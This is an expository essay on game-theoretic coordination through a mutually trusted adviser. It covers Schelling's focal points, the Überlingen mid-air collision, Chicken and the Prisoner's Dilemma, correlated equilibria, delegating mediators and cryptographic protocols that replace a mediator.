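# Following a mutually trusted adviser as a way to cooperate with little or no communication

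## Two agents, several possible agreements and little communication

Two agents who can say little or nothing to each other beforehand can still coordinate by following an adviser they both trust. An agent is anyone who makes a choice, such as a person, a company or a government. The adviser is a third party, real or imagined, whose recommendation both agents intend to follow. If each expects the other to turn to the same adviser, they can choose matching actions without negotiating. The idea belongs to game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, and no single work founded it. The economist Thomas Schelling explained how people coordinate without talking, and Roger Myerson, also an economist, extended his account to arbitrators. Other parts of the idea come from game theorists' work on mediators and from online discussion of cooperation between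 agents who can never make contact.

Two flight crews faced a problem of this kind on the night of 1 July 2002, when a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 freighter converged at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. They would have been safe if one had climbed and the other descended, and it made no difference to either crew which did which. The first alarm came fifty seconds before the impact. According to the FAA case study *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a controller in Zurich told the Tupolev's crew to descend seven seconds after that alarm. Another seven seconds later, the two aircraft's collision-avoidance computers, which coordinate their advice with each other, instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed the computer, so both aircraft descended. The Boeing's crew reported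 its descent to Zurich thirteen seconds before the collision, but by then the controller was at another screen dealing with another aircraft. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

Either source of advice might have saved them if both crews had followed it. The computers had picked opposite directions. And since the aircraft met at 34,890 feet, the Boeing would probably have passed about 1,100 feet above the descending Tupolev if it had stayed at its cruising altitude of 36,000 feet. But one airline had trained its pilots to put the controller's instructions first, and the other the computer's. The German accident investigators, in the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), blamed the late instruction and thin night staffing in Zurich, but also counted incomplete and partly contradictory rules about the computers among the causes. Three months after the accident, they had already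 recommended an international rule giving the computer's advice priority over the controller's. Under such a rule, both crews know whose advice to follow, although the rule itself doesn't specify which aircraft climbs.

Bandwidth is the amount of information two agents can exchange before they act. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Deciding which of two aircraft climbs takes one bit, but the crews over Überlingen never settled this between themselves.

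### The meeting in New York

The best-known example of coordination without communication comes from *An Essay on Bargaining* and the chapter that follows it in Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960). You have to meet somebody in New York City, but nobody has told you where. You have no prior understanding with the other person and no way to contact them, and they face the same problem. Each of you has to choose a place and a time. In Schelling's sample, which he called unscientific, a majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon.

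The puzzle is hard because so many answers would work. If the other person is going to the Brooklyn Bridge, you should go there too, and the same holds for every other spot in the city. Each of these meetings is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, explains why game theorists rely on the concept. If everybody believed a prediction that was not an equilibrium, at least one agent would do better by departing from it, which would make the prediction false. So if a game has exactly one equilibrium, that equilibrium is the only prediction rational agents can share. With thousands of equilibria, the argument still rules out everything else, but it gives no reason to prefer Grand Central to the bridge. Thinking harder doesn't help by itself, because each agent's best choice depends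 on a guess about the other's choice, which depends in turn on a guess about the first agent's.

Schelling illustrated a solution with a couple who lose each other in a department store. They need a meeting place so obvious that each is sure the other is sure that it is obvious to both. Game theorists call a fact common knowledge when both agents know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. If two shoppers each read the same small notice in private, both know what it says, but this is not common knowledge because neither can count on the other having seen it. A huge sign in the middle of the shop comes much closer, because each shopper can see that the other cannot miss it.

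A focal point, or Schelling point, is an option that each agent picks because it stands out and each expects the other to notice this. It also needs to be unique, since a couple who lose each other in a shop with several lost-property offices have no single obvious place to meet. Schelling tested this with maps on which two parachutists had to find each other. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven people who chose the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads each picked a different one.

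What stands out also depends on who is choosing. Schelling explained the Grand Central result in a 2005 interview with Steelman, published as *Thomas Schelling*. Many of his respondents had been students at Yale, at a time when most New England colleges admitted only men or only women. Couples met in New York, the trains ran to Grand Central, and people usually waited at the information desk. Students he asked later "almost never give that response". A forum post, *The Prototypical Negotiation Game*, names the Empire State Building at noon as the most popular answer, but cites no survey. The puzzle grew out of a road trip on which Schelling and two friends lost one another in San Antonio. They spent the afternoon separately working out where they would meet if it happened again, and all three chose the main post office. They had been collecting their mail at main post offices along the way,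 which a stranger could not have known.

Agents who can communicate may still have this problem. In the forum post, two friends who can call each other agree to meet halfway, but both are lazy, and each can shift the midpoint by lying about where he is. If each expects the other to lie, neither believes what he hears, so the call adds no bandwidth for reaching an agreement and they again have to look for a landmark.

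### Two games

The New York meeting involves no conflict, because neither person cares where they meet. Most agreements worth having involve some conflict, and two small games show the different forms it can take. In both games, each agent chooses C (cooperate) or D (defect) without seeing the other's choice. Each cell gives the first agent's payoff, then the second's, in units of whatever that agent cares about.

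The game of Chicken takes its name from a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. C means yielding and D means holding course.

| Chicken | Second agent: C | Second agent: D |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent: C** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| **First agent: D** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

An agent should yield if it expects the other to hold course, since it then gets 1 instead of 0, and hold course if it expects the other to yield, since it then gets 5 instead of 4. There are therefore two equilibria, each with one agent yielding and the other holding course. If both yield, each gets 4, but this is not an equilibrium because either agent could get 5 by holding course instead. So the two must settle who yields, and each prefers that the other does.

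They could also leave it to chance. If each independently plays C half the time, C and D both earn 2.5 on average, so neither can gain by doing anything else and this is a third equilibrium. It is wasteful, because a quarter of the time both play D and get nothing. The waste is greater in Myerson's version, where two people can each claim an asset worth 9 and each loses 1 if they fight. If nothing indicates who should have it, each claims with probability 9/10. Each then gets zero on average, because the fights and the occasions when neither claims use up the asset's whole value.

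Schelling's small, informal experiments suggest that when agents prefer different equilibria, a weak focal point does little for the agent it disfavours. In one version of heads or tails, two players won only if their choices matched. On heads A got $3 and B got $2, and on tails the prizes were reversed. Sixteen of 22 people in A's position chose heads, and so did 15 of 22 in B's. Pairing every A with every B gives a match 58 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for coin-tossing, which is a more modest improvement than Schelling's description of the result as substantially better than chance implies. The average A would have earned about $1.66, compared with $1.25 from coin-tossing, while the average B would have earned almost exactly $1.25 either way. A stronger convention, alphabetical order, worked better. Three players had to write the letters A, B and C in the same order, and the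 largest prize went to the player whose letter came first. Thirty-three of 40 people wrote them alphabetically, including most of the C's, whom that order put at a disadvantage.

The second game is the Prisoner's Dilemma.

| Prisoner's Dilemma | Second agent: C | Second agent: D |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent: C** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **First agent: D** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here each agent does better by defecting, whatever the other does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. The only equilibrium is for both to defect, which leaves each with 1 when both could have had 3. Cooperation fails because each agent would gain by abandoning the outcome they both prefer to mutual defection, not because either is unsure what the other will do.

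A prominent sign saying "cooperate", or an adviser who said the same, would not help two selfish agents who play this game only once, because an agent who expected the other to obey would do best to defect. Myerson makes the same point about political leaders. Their exhortation can move people from a bad equilibrium to a better one, but rational people will drift away from a plan that is not an equilibrium. Selfish agents can have a reason to cooperate if a second game follows that has both a friendly and a hostile equilibrium, because they can treat the friendly one as a reward for cooperating in the first. In an example from Myerson's lecture notes, defecting in the first game gains an agent 2 but loses it 3 in the second, so cooperating is the better choice.

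### When nothing stands out

In Chicken, and in any bargain where both sides would rather agree than fail to, a focal point could in principle determine which agreement they reach. The usual candidate is an equal split. Schelling asked people to divide $100 with a partner by each writing down a claim without communicating. If the two claims came to more than $100, both would get nothing. Thirty-six of the 40 people claimed $50.

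The result depends a good deal on how simple the problem is. Schelling also asked two people with incomes of $100 and $150 to share a tax bill of $25, again without communicating. Logically this is the same kind of division, but most people chose shares of $10 and $15, in proportion to their incomes. When he added family sizes, spending habits and other data, most people went back to splitting the bill evenly. So even when extra information obscures a subtle clue, such as the ratio of incomes, people can still coordinate on a cruder one, such as an even split, if there is one.

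Two agents often have no obvious agreement to choose. Even an equal split needs a single quantity to divide and a unit that both sides accept. Suppose two villages share a flood bank that needs rebuilding. They might divide the work by length, hours of labour, money spent or the area of land protected, and each division would be equal in some sense. Each village can see that all of these are reasonable, but not which one the other will pick. Precedent would decide the matter if the villages had rebuilt the bank before. In a new situation they have no precedent, and in a complicated one they may have several that conflict.

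Schelling's military puzzle shows how easily coordination can fail. Two commanders had to draw the same boundary on a map without consulting each other, or their troops would fight. Well over half of the participants drew it along the river. The map's roads offered more ways to divide the land, so nobody could tell which road the other commander would choose. Without the river, everyone would have been in the position of the fifteen people who ignored it. Those fifteen drew fourteen different lines, and of the 56 ways to pair them across the two sides, one produced a match.

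Agents can sometimes reach an agreement with little communication by settling on a very simple one. Schelling thought this was why the armies of the Second World War converged on using no poison gas at all. "Some gas" would have raised the questions of how much, where and against whom, and no answer to those was obvious enough for both sides to settle on without discussion. But the one option both sides can recognise may be unfair to one of them, or worse for both than an agreement they could have reached by talking. And if the task is to divide up work, set dates and provide for things going wrong, there may be no simple option.

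A plan of that sort takes many bits to describe, and naming a person or an institution usually takes far fewer. Schelling's lost couple would find each other if they both saw a sign from the management suggesting that they meet at the information booth. This would work even if the booth were a poor choice, since "beggars cannot be choosers about the source of their signal". In Myerson's example, two rival claimants take their dispute to a mutual friend. In both cases the answer comes from a third party, and the two agents need only look to the same one. The proposal is that agents who cannot work out a joint plan should agree on whom to ask instead of on what to do. Each follows the advice that this adviser gives, or would give, and expects the other to do the same.

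## How an agreement to follow an adviser works

Schelling came close to this proposal when he wrote about traffic jams. In his example, a bystander steps into a blocked intersection and directs the cars. The bystander cannot punish drivers who refuse to follow directions. Some drivers have to wait for others, but even those who wait longest get away sooner than they would have otherwise. Coordination, Schelling wrote, "requires the common acceptance of some source of suggestion". He also remarked that two people who distrust each other may find a third person they both trust to hold the stakes.

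No single text appears to describe the whole arrangement. The nearest term is Myerson's focal arbitrator, someone whose public suggestion determines which equilibrium the players expect and therefore play. In game theory, a mediator is a third party that sends each player a recommendation. The idea that an adviser's name can replace a long agreement is an inference from work on focal arbitrators and mediators, and from forum posts about advisers whom the agents only imagine.

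### Choosing, describing, asking and acting

Suppose the two villages that share a damaged flood bank both trust a retired engineer who has worked for each of them. To use her advice, they must both choose her, describe the damage to her, get a recommendation for each village, and then act on it.

If one village asks the engineer while the other follows an old drainage handbook, they may rebuild one stretch twice and leave another open. Either source might have worked if both villages had used it, as over Überlingen. *The Optimal Way to Play the Most Difficult Repeated Coordination Games* (2021) describes a similar problem in abstract games where players repeatedly try to make matching choices. Two methods of play can both be optimal, yet a group that mixes them can miss the best result. Repeated attempts help because failures give the players something to refer to. In one example, two players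 who have failed to match twice can be certain of matching on the third try, because the options they have already tried now stand out.

The villages could avoid a mix-up by sending a message that names the engineer, provided it arrives. *Modeling Human Ad Hoc Coordination* (2016) discusses a puzzle that computer scientists devised to show that processors cannot reach consensus over an unreliable message system. If the upstream village sends a letter, it can't be sure the letter arrived until it gets a reply, and then the downstream village can't be sure the reply arrived. However many letters get through, the sender of the last one can't be sure it arrived, so the choice of engineer never becomes common knowledge.

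One-way communication creates a different problem, because the sender can use it to get its way. Schelling pointed out that when a couple is arguing by telephone about where to meet for dinner, the wife wins if she announces where she is going and hangs up. Similarly, a village that sends the only message could name an adviser who favours it.

Once both villages have picked the engineer, she needs to know what she is advising on. The villages may describe the same bank differently without meaning to mislead her, one reporting the length of the broken stretches and the other the cost of repairing them. Schelling thought that much of the skill in bargaining lay in choosing how to describe the problem. If a committee has to share out costs, calling the payments "dues" instead of "taxes" in its terms of reference already favours some answers over others, as does having its staff prepare figures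 on national income instead of the balance of payments. A party that dislikes the answer a description favours can introduce so many competing definitions that no answer is obvious.

The villages may also lie. If the engineer gives less work to a village with fewer able-bodied people, both villages have a reason to undercount theirs, like the two friends who lied about where they were. The villages could prevent this by choosing advice that doesn't depend on what they report. The landmark in *The Prototypical Negotiation Game* is trustworthy because lying doesn't change where it is. An engineer who always divided the work at the bridge would be just as hard to manipulate, but she couldn't allow for real differences between the villages.

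Or she could make exaggeration risky. Horner, Morelli and Squintani modelled two disputants who may each be strong or weak and who report their strength to an arbitrator. Under the optimal scheme, the arbitrator sometimes brings about war when both claim to be strong, so that a weak side has no reason to pretend. The drawback is that two strong sides who report truthfully sometimes end up fighting.

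Small, honest errors matter most in close cases. Suppose the engineer's rule is to repair the old bank if the flood has destroyed less than 40 per cent of it, and otherwise to build a new one further back. If one village measures the damage at 39 per cent and the other at 41, they will start on different projects. The villages could still fail to match if each gradually raised its chance of building a new bank as the damage got worse. *Buridan's ass in coordination games*, a forum post, proves that there is then a point at which players who choose independently match only half the time.

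The post's solution is randomness that both players share. The engineer could pick her cut-off at random between 30 and 50 per cent and announce it. Villages whose measurements differed by two percentage points would then start on different projects at most one time in ten.

She then has to tell each village specifically what to do. "Share the work fairly" wouldn't settle who does what, and even "rebuild your own half" fails if they disagree about where halfway is. Schelling wrote that rebels without leaders need a signal so clear that everyone can be sure everyone else reads it the same way. An outsider can supply one, even with no other claim to lead them. He also counted the white line down the centre of a road as a mediator. The line leaves little to interpret, and it doesn't have to be exactly in the middle, because drivers on the narrower side would still rather keep to it than have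 no line.

The engineer might prefer to speak to each village separately so that she can use facts that neither wants the other to learn. A mediator can, for example, compare two secret offers and reveal only whether they are compatible. But a village that hears only its own instructions can't check that they fit the other's, or that the other has received any. Some agents also deliberately avoid receiving instructions. In another of Schelling's traffic examples, a driver avoids looking at the policeman because drivers who plainly saw the signal and ignored it get a ticket, while those who missed it may only seem stupid.

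Finally, each village has to do its part. Advice cannot produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In other games, whether an agent follows advice depends on what it could gain by departing from it after hearing it, not on whether it likes the advice. At Schelling's square dance, everyone may dislike the caller's choices, but nobody can dance anything else while the caller has the microphone. *Communication, Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values* (Heller and Kuzmics, 2020) studies agreements that pass a stricter test, called communication-proofness. After the players have talked, they must not be able to agree, by talking again, to move to an equilibrium that is better for some and worse for none. The dancers' arrangement fails this test, since they would change the dance if they could confer. Agents with very little bandwidth may likewise have to follow advice that both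 would abandon if they could talk for five minutes.

Schelling thought that arbitration needed enforcement. The players might give the referee the power to punish them, or something valuable to hold, such as a deposit from each village. But in the model by Horner and colleagues, a mediator who can only propose deals that both sides will want to keep prevents conflict as effectively as an arbitrator who can impose a deal.

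### Live, recorded and predicted advice

The example so far assumes that the engineer is available to answer. A live adviser like this can hear the facts, clear up misunderstandings and deal with situations that nobody foresaw. The collision-avoidance computers over Überlingen were live advisers, and several recent proposals would give AI systems a similar job. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes neutral systems that find agreements between automated negotiators, and neutral AI adjudicators that settle disputes cheaply.

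*LLMs as Trusted Mediators* describes an untested design in more detail. The mediator is a large language model running inside a cryptographically secured environment. The parties inspect and approve its code and instructions beforehand. Each party then gives the mediator its terms in secret, and the parties learn only whether a deal is possible.

But a live adviser needs a working channel to both agents at the right moment, and the controller in Zurich was busy when the Boeing's crew called.

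If the engineer has died, she may have left a handbook, or records of how she settled earlier disputes. The villages can consult these without reaching anyone, and neither village can talk her into changing her advice. According to *The Prototypical Negotiation Game*, shops get a similar benefit from clerks who have no power to change prices, because customers can't haggle with them. Precedents can guide people even when the cases have little in common. Schelling observed that a strike settlement or an international debt settlement often sets the pattern for those that follow. A number of Middle Eastern oil-royalty agreements converged on an even split within a few years of the Second World War.

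When the villages have only papers to go on, however, each must decide for itself which of the engineer's old cases most resembles the present one, and they may pick different cases.

Villages with neither the engineer nor her papers can still each try to predict what she would have recommended. They then depend heavily on their own reasoning, and two villages that know her equally well may predict different answers. AI systems could face the same difficulty. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, a forum post, concludes that people have no strong reason to expect artificial general intelligences (AI systems with abilities as broad as a person's) to converge on ways of bargaining similar enough to make their demands compatible.

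### What the agents save

Following an adviser reduces communication most when the agents have to agree before they know what they will face. Suppose a flood could damage the bank in any of 1,024 ways, and the villages have four possible joint plans in each case. Picking one of four plans takes 2 bits, so an agreement that covers every case takes 1,024 × 2 = 2,048 bits. Naming one of 16 advisers takes only 4 bits, because four yes-or-no answers can distinguish 16 possibilities. If one adviser is so obvious that each village expects the other to choose it, they don't need to exchange any bits.

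These numbers make the adviser's advantage look somewhat larger than it is. If the villages could wait until both had seen the damage and then exchange a message, they would need only 2 bits to choose a plan, which is less than it takes to name the adviser. Naming the adviser takes fewer bits than choosing a plan for each case once the agreement has to cover at least three cases. An agreement with a simple pattern, such as using the first plan every time, would also take far fewer than 2,048 bits to state.

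Agents who can communicate freely need an adviser less. *Mediated Cheap Talk Design* cites a result that participants can usually replace a trusted mediator by talking over private channels where each can verify who is speaking. To do so, they must either have a way to punish one another or accept a small probability of error.

The villages still need the information that a full agreement would contain, but they acquire it earlier, as shared knowledge of the adviser. Four bits are too few to hold 2,048 bits of instructions, so they can only point to instructions that exist elsewhere. A handbook that covers every case has to contain the plans, and both villages need a copy before the flood. To predict the engineer's answers, both villages need to have already learned how she thinks.

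If the adviser is alive to answer, some of the communication happens only after a case arises. She needs 10 bits to learn which of the 1,024 cases it is, and each village needs 2 bits from her to learn the plan. These bits travel between her and the villages, so they don't use up the bandwidth between the villages. Both villages must still know in advance who she is, how to reach her and why the other trusts her.

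Agents who talk to each other also rely on what they already share. In 1976, the game theorist Robert Aumann proved a theorem about honest, rational agents with a common prior, meaning that they assigned the same probabilities before either saw any evidence. If their opinions on a topic are common knowledge, those opinions must be equal. Building on this theorem, Aaronson showed in *The Complexity of Agreement* that such agents can reach approximate agreement in a conversation of reasonable length, but they need the common prior before they start talking.

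Naming an adviser also greatly limits the villages' choice. With four plans for each of 1,024 cases, there are 2²⁰⁴⁸ possible agreements, but naming an adviser lets the villages choose among at most 16. If none of those matches what they would have worked out together, they have to accept something worse.

Agents also can't count on having an obvious adviser. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) contains a mathematical model in which each player has a salience function, a rule for how strongly each option stands out to that player. Players whose salience functions differ generally have no unique focal point, but the paper describes two exceptions. In the first, the players agree on a single option that stands out from the rest, but on nothing else. The villages would be in this position if they both put the engineer first but ranked every other adviser differently. In the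 second, different options stand out to different players, but a shared ordering still leads them to the same one.

### When it is worth taking part

An agent that follows the advice alone may end up worse off than if it had done nothing. Suppose one of two villages gains 10 if their actions match, loses 5 if it follows the advice alone, and gets 0 if it stays out. If *p* is the chance of a match, taking part is worth 10*p* − 5(1 − *p*) = 15*p* − 5 on average, so the village should take part if *p* is greater than 1/3.

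The game in *Modeling Human Ad Hoc Coordination* has the same payoff structure in one of its two possible states of the world. In that state, acting together gives the highest payoff, and acting alone gives less than the certain payoff of staying out. In the other state, even acting together gives less than staying out. Two villages that both followed the same bad advice would be in this second state, which the threshold of 1/3 does not account for.

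To estimate *p*, a village can multiply the chances that each step of the arrangement succeeds. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that the villages have a 0.8 chance of picking the same adviser. If they do, they have a 0.7 chance of reading the advice in the same way, and if they do that too, the other village has a 0.9 chance of obeying. The chance of a match is then 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504, and the expected gain from taking part is 15 × 0.504 − 5 = 2.56. Although each step is likely to succeed, the arrangement as a whole would fail almost half the time. If the chance of picking the same adviser were only 0.5, the chance of a match would fall to 0.315, and the village should stay out because it would lose about 0.28 on average by taking part.

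This calculation multiplies conditional probabilities. The 0.7 is the chance that both villages read the advice the same way, given that they have picked the same adviser, and the 0.9 is likewise conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. The steps are usually related. Villages that both think of the engineer have probably had similar dealings with her, which makes them more likely to read her advice the same way. A village that used the general chance of two villages agreeing on a reading would therefore underestimate its prospects.

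Some agents cannot stay out. The crews over Überlingen had to climb, descend or hold their altitude, and whether each option was safe depended on what the other aircraft did. Such an agent does best to follow the adviser that offers the highest chance of a match, even if that chance is below 1/3.

The figures also hold only if the other agent is looking for an adviser. In an example from *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, you have agreed to meet someone in Paris tomorrow, but not where or when, and you have just lost your phone and computer. The other person may have sent you the details and assumed you have them, so you don't know whether they are also trying to think of an obvious place to meet. A village with the same doubt should multiply the 0.504 by the chance that the other village is taking part. The result exceeds 1/3 only if that chance is above about 66 per cent.

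If both villages stay out, neither can gain by following the advice alone, so staying out is also an equilibrium. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. *The Schelling Choice is Rabbit, not Stag*, another forum post, allows that some communities have norms in favour of hunting the stag, but advises people in modern Western society not to assume that theirs does. Villages that have never followed a common adviser have no such norm. Unless a village has good reason to expect the other to consult the engineer, it may do better to patch its own stretch of the bank.

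## When each agent has reason to follow the advice

Two agents who choose the same adviser and understand its advice can still be tempted to disobey. An adviser can remove that temptation by publicly recommending a Nash equilibrium. If both crews over Überlingen had heard "the Tupolev descends and the Boeing climbs", neither could have gained by disobeying, as long as it expected the other to comply. Myerson's focal arbitrator gives this kind of advice.

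An adviser can sometimes achieve better results by speaking to each agent privately than by making any public announcement. Aumann showed this in 1974, when he defined the correlated equilibrium, a rule for drawing recommendations under which each agent does best by following its own recommendation if the others follow theirs.

### Private advice in Chicken

Dodis, Halevi and Rabin (2000), in *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem*, explain the idea with Aumann's example of the game of Chicken, using the payoffs given earlier, where C means yielding and D means holding course. An adviser draws one of three outcomes at random and tells each agent only its own move.

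| The adviser draws | Chance | First agent gets | Second agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| C for both | 1/3 | 4 | 4 |
| C for the first, D for the second | 1/3 | 1 | 5 |
| D for the first, C for the second | 1/3 | 5 | 1 |

An agent that hears D knows that the other has heard C, because the adviser never tells both to hold course. It gets 5 by obeying and would get 4 by yielding, so it obeys. If an agent hears C, the other is equally likely to have heard C or D. Obeying then gives the first agent ½ × 4 + ½ × 1 = 2.5 on average, and holding course gives it ½ × 5 + ½ × 0, which is also 2.5. The first agent is indifferent, which satisfies the definition of a correlated equilibrium because it gains nothing by disobeying.

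Before hearing the advice, each agent has an expected payoff of (4 + 1 + 5) / 3 = 10/3, or about 3.33. If they took turns holding course, or tossed a coin to decide who yields, each would average 3. Following the advice does better because sometimes both yield and each gets 4.

In Chicken, the adviser has to keep each agent's instructions secret from the other. If it announced that both should yield, either agent could get 5 by holding course, and the plan would fail. This secrecy makes the better result possible, although in the previous section it left a village with no way to check that its instructions fitted the other's.

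An indifferent agent has only a weak reason to obey, but the adviser can strengthen it by changing the odds slightly. Suppose it draws mutual yielding with probability 0.30 and each of the other two outcomes with probability 0.35. An agent that hears C now gets about 2.38 by obeying and 2.31 by holding course, while the average payoff falls only from 3.33 to 3.30. The adviser can't raise the probability of mutual yielding above a third and split the rest evenly, because an agent that heard C would then do better to hold course.

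The general rule is the obedience condition. Suppose the first agent hears the recommendation *a*, and let *a′* be anything else it could do. It has reason to obey if

Σ P(*b* | *a*) × *u*(*a*, *b*) ≥ Σ P(*b* | *a*) × *u*(*a′*, *b*).

Each sum runs over every recommendation *b* the other agent might have heard. P(*b* | *a*) is the chance that the other heard *b*, given that this agent heard *a*, and *u* is this agent's payoff. The left side is the average payoff from obeying, and the right side is the average payoff from doing *a′* while the other obeys. In a correlated equilibrium, the condition holds for both agents, for every recommendation they might hear and every alternative action. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which one agent's recommendation carries no information about the other's.

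The condition assumes that the other agent will obey, but an agent may doubt this. In Chicken, an agent that hears D should still hold course if it thinks the other is more likely than not to yield. An agent that hears C is more sensitive to doubt. Yielding becomes strictly better if it suspects that the other sometimes holds course against advice, but holding course becomes better if it suspects that the other sometimes yields when advised to hold course. Laboratory experiments have tested how far people obey such recommendations.

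Private advice fails to produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, just as a public sign does. Each agent does better by defecting whatever the other does, so keeping it unsure of the other's move gives it no reason to cooperate. In the only correlated equilibrium, the adviser always tells both agents to defect.

### An adviser that acts for the agents

Monderer and Tennenholtz got around this problem with a more powerful mediator that can make an agent's move for it if the agent agrees. *Game-Theoretic Recommendations* (Tennenholtz, 2008) describes how this would work in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If both agents delegate, the mediator cooperates for both. If only one delegates, the mediator defects for that agent.

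Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz, in *Group Dominant Strategies*, set this out as a new game with a third option, delegating. With the payoffs used earlier, it looks like this:

| Mediated Prisoner's Dilemma | Second agent: C | Second agent: D | Second agent: delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First agent: C** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |
| **First agent: D** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **First agent: delegate** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

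If the second agent delegates, the first agent gets 3 by delegating too, 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating on its own. If the second agent defects, the first gets 1 whether it delegates or defects. If the second agent cooperates on its own, the first gets 5 either way. So delegating is never worse than defecting, and it is better when the other agent also delegates. The same reasoning applies to the second agent.

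Delegating is much safer than following the engineer's advice, which was worthwhile only if the chance of a match was above 1/3. An agent that delegates alone in the Prisoner's Dilemma ends up no worse off than if it had defected. There is also no outcome that both agents would prefer to mutual delegation, whereas both would leave mutual defection if they could do so together.

Mutual defection is still an equilibrium. An agent that expects the other to defect gets 1 whether it delegates or defects, so it may not bother to delegate. Even a small fee for using the mediator gives it a reason not to. With a fee of 0.5, and an opponent who will either delegate or defect, an agent should delegate only if it thinks the other is more than 1/4 likely to delegate. The agents then have to count on each other again, though less than the villages did.

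In Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz's account, the mediator can't fine anyone, forbid any action or make anybody use it, but an agent that delegates to it signs a contract and can't take its decision back. If the two villages put their labourers under the engineer's command, each must be unable to recall its own labourers once the other's have started work. The mediator also has to do exactly what the contract specifies, and both agents have to know that it will.

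The mediator must also find out who has delegated before it acts. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it needs to know nothing else, but Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz show that this is true of almost no other game. To give agents an equally strong reason to delegate in other games, the mediator usually has to see and respond to what everyone else has chosen. They imagine it on a network router that all the players' moves pass through. Two agents who can barely communicate may not have a mediator that can see their moves.

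In Chicken, the same contract would let the agents do better than they do with private advice. If the mediator yields for both agents when both delegate, and holds course for an agent that delegates alone, mutual delegation is an equilibrium that gives each agent 4 instead of 3.33. An agent that tried to exploit the other's delegation by holding course would get 0, because the mediator would hold course too. But delegating alone is risky here, because if the other agent holds course, the delegator gets 0, when it could have had 1 by yielding. So if the other agent will either delegate or hold course, an agent should delegate only if it thinks the chance of the other delegating is above 1/4.

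Another way to make agents obey is to promise them money. In an example of Tennenholtz's, two agents each choose between a fast and a slow service provider. An agent gets 6 if it has the fast provider to itself and 4 if it has the slow one to itself. If they share a provider, each gets half as much, so both prefer to split up, but each wants the fast one. The adviser promises to pay the first agent 10 if both choose the fast provider, and the second agent 10 if both choose the slow one. The first agent now does best by choosing the fast provider, and the second by choosing the slow one, whatever the other does. They therefore split up, and the adviser pays nothing.

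Each agent now has a reason to follow the advice even if it doubts that the other will, as long as it believes the adviser would pay. Tennenholtz reports that an adviser can secure an outcome this way without paying anything if and only if the outcome is a Nash equilibrium of the original game. Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma isn't one, so the adviser would actually have to pay each agent at least 2 to cancel what that agent could gain by defecting.

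### Replacing the adviser with talk

Bárány proved that two agents who only talk to each other can't, in general, achieve what they could with an adviser who speaks to each of them privately. Both hear everything that either says, so neither ends the conversation with the kind of private hint about the other's move that the adviser supplied in Chicken. They can therefore only settle on a Nash equilibrium, using the conversation to choose one or to toss a coin between several. In Chicken, the best they can do on equal terms is 3 each.

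Dodis and colleagues found a way past this limit by assuming that the agents have limited computing power. An agent can then hold an encrypted message without being able to read it. In Chicken, the two agents would start from a list of the adviser's three possible draws, and then run the protocol in four steps:

1. The first agent shuffles the list, encrypts every move on it separately and sends the result to the second.
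2. The second agent picks a row at random, without being able to read it. It takes the first agent's encrypted move from that row, scrambles the encryption afresh without changing the move inside, and sends it back.
3. The first agent decrypts the move and learns its own part, but can't tell which row it came from. It then reveals all the second agent's moves in their shuffled order, along with the information needed to check them against the encrypted list.
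4. The second agent looks up the row it picked and learns its own part.

The third step reveals two C's and one D as the second agent's possible moves. If the second agent finds a C in its row, it can't tell whether the first agent also yields in that row or holds course. It would have had the same uncertainty if the adviser had told it to play C.

Either agent could try to cheat, for example by sending a list with the wrong moves on it. Each must therefore supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that it followed the steps and reveals nothing else. If one agent is caught cheating or stops early, the other plays the move that keeps the cheater's payoff as low as possible. In Chicken, that move is to hold course. The cheater can then get at most 1, whereas it could have expected at least 2.5 by following the protocol.

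That threat is believable in Chicken, because holding course against an agent that yields brings 5. In other games, punishing a cheat may hurt the punisher too, and an agent that realises this may cheat anyway. *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols*, a 2010 paper, gives a version of the protocol that avoids such empty threats for some correlated equilibria. But Hubáček, Nielsen and Rosen (2013), in *Limits on the Power of Cryptographic Cheap Talk*, proved that in some two-player games no cryptographic protocol can replace the mediator without relying on empty threats.

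*Correlation without Mediation* reaches a more favourable result for what it calls "cheap" procedures before play. These can come arbitrarily close to a correlated equilibrium if each player has at least two different Nash payoffs and expects more from the correlated equilibrium than the worst of them. The equilibrium's probabilities must also be ratios of whole numbers. Aumann's scheme for Chicken qualifies, since each agent expects 3.33 and its worst Nash payoff is 1. With two players, though, the procedure must involve more than plain conversation because of Bárány's limit.

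The cryptographic protocol requires too much communication for agents with little bandwidth. Dodis and colleagues designed it to be efficient, and it needs only five messages, but the messages are long. An ordinary length for an encrypted move is 4,096 bits with ElGamal, one of the encryption schemes they suggest. At that length, the list of six encrypted moves sent in the first step takes 24,576 bits. The proofs add more bits and account for most of the computing.

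Two agents who can each send one bit at the same time could use those bits as a coin toss instead. The first agent yields if the bits match and the second yields if they differ, which gives each an average payoff of 3. The protocol uses more than 12,000 times as many bits to raise this to 3.33. An adviser can get them the same 3.33 by sending one bit to each agent, and the agents don't have to send each other anything.

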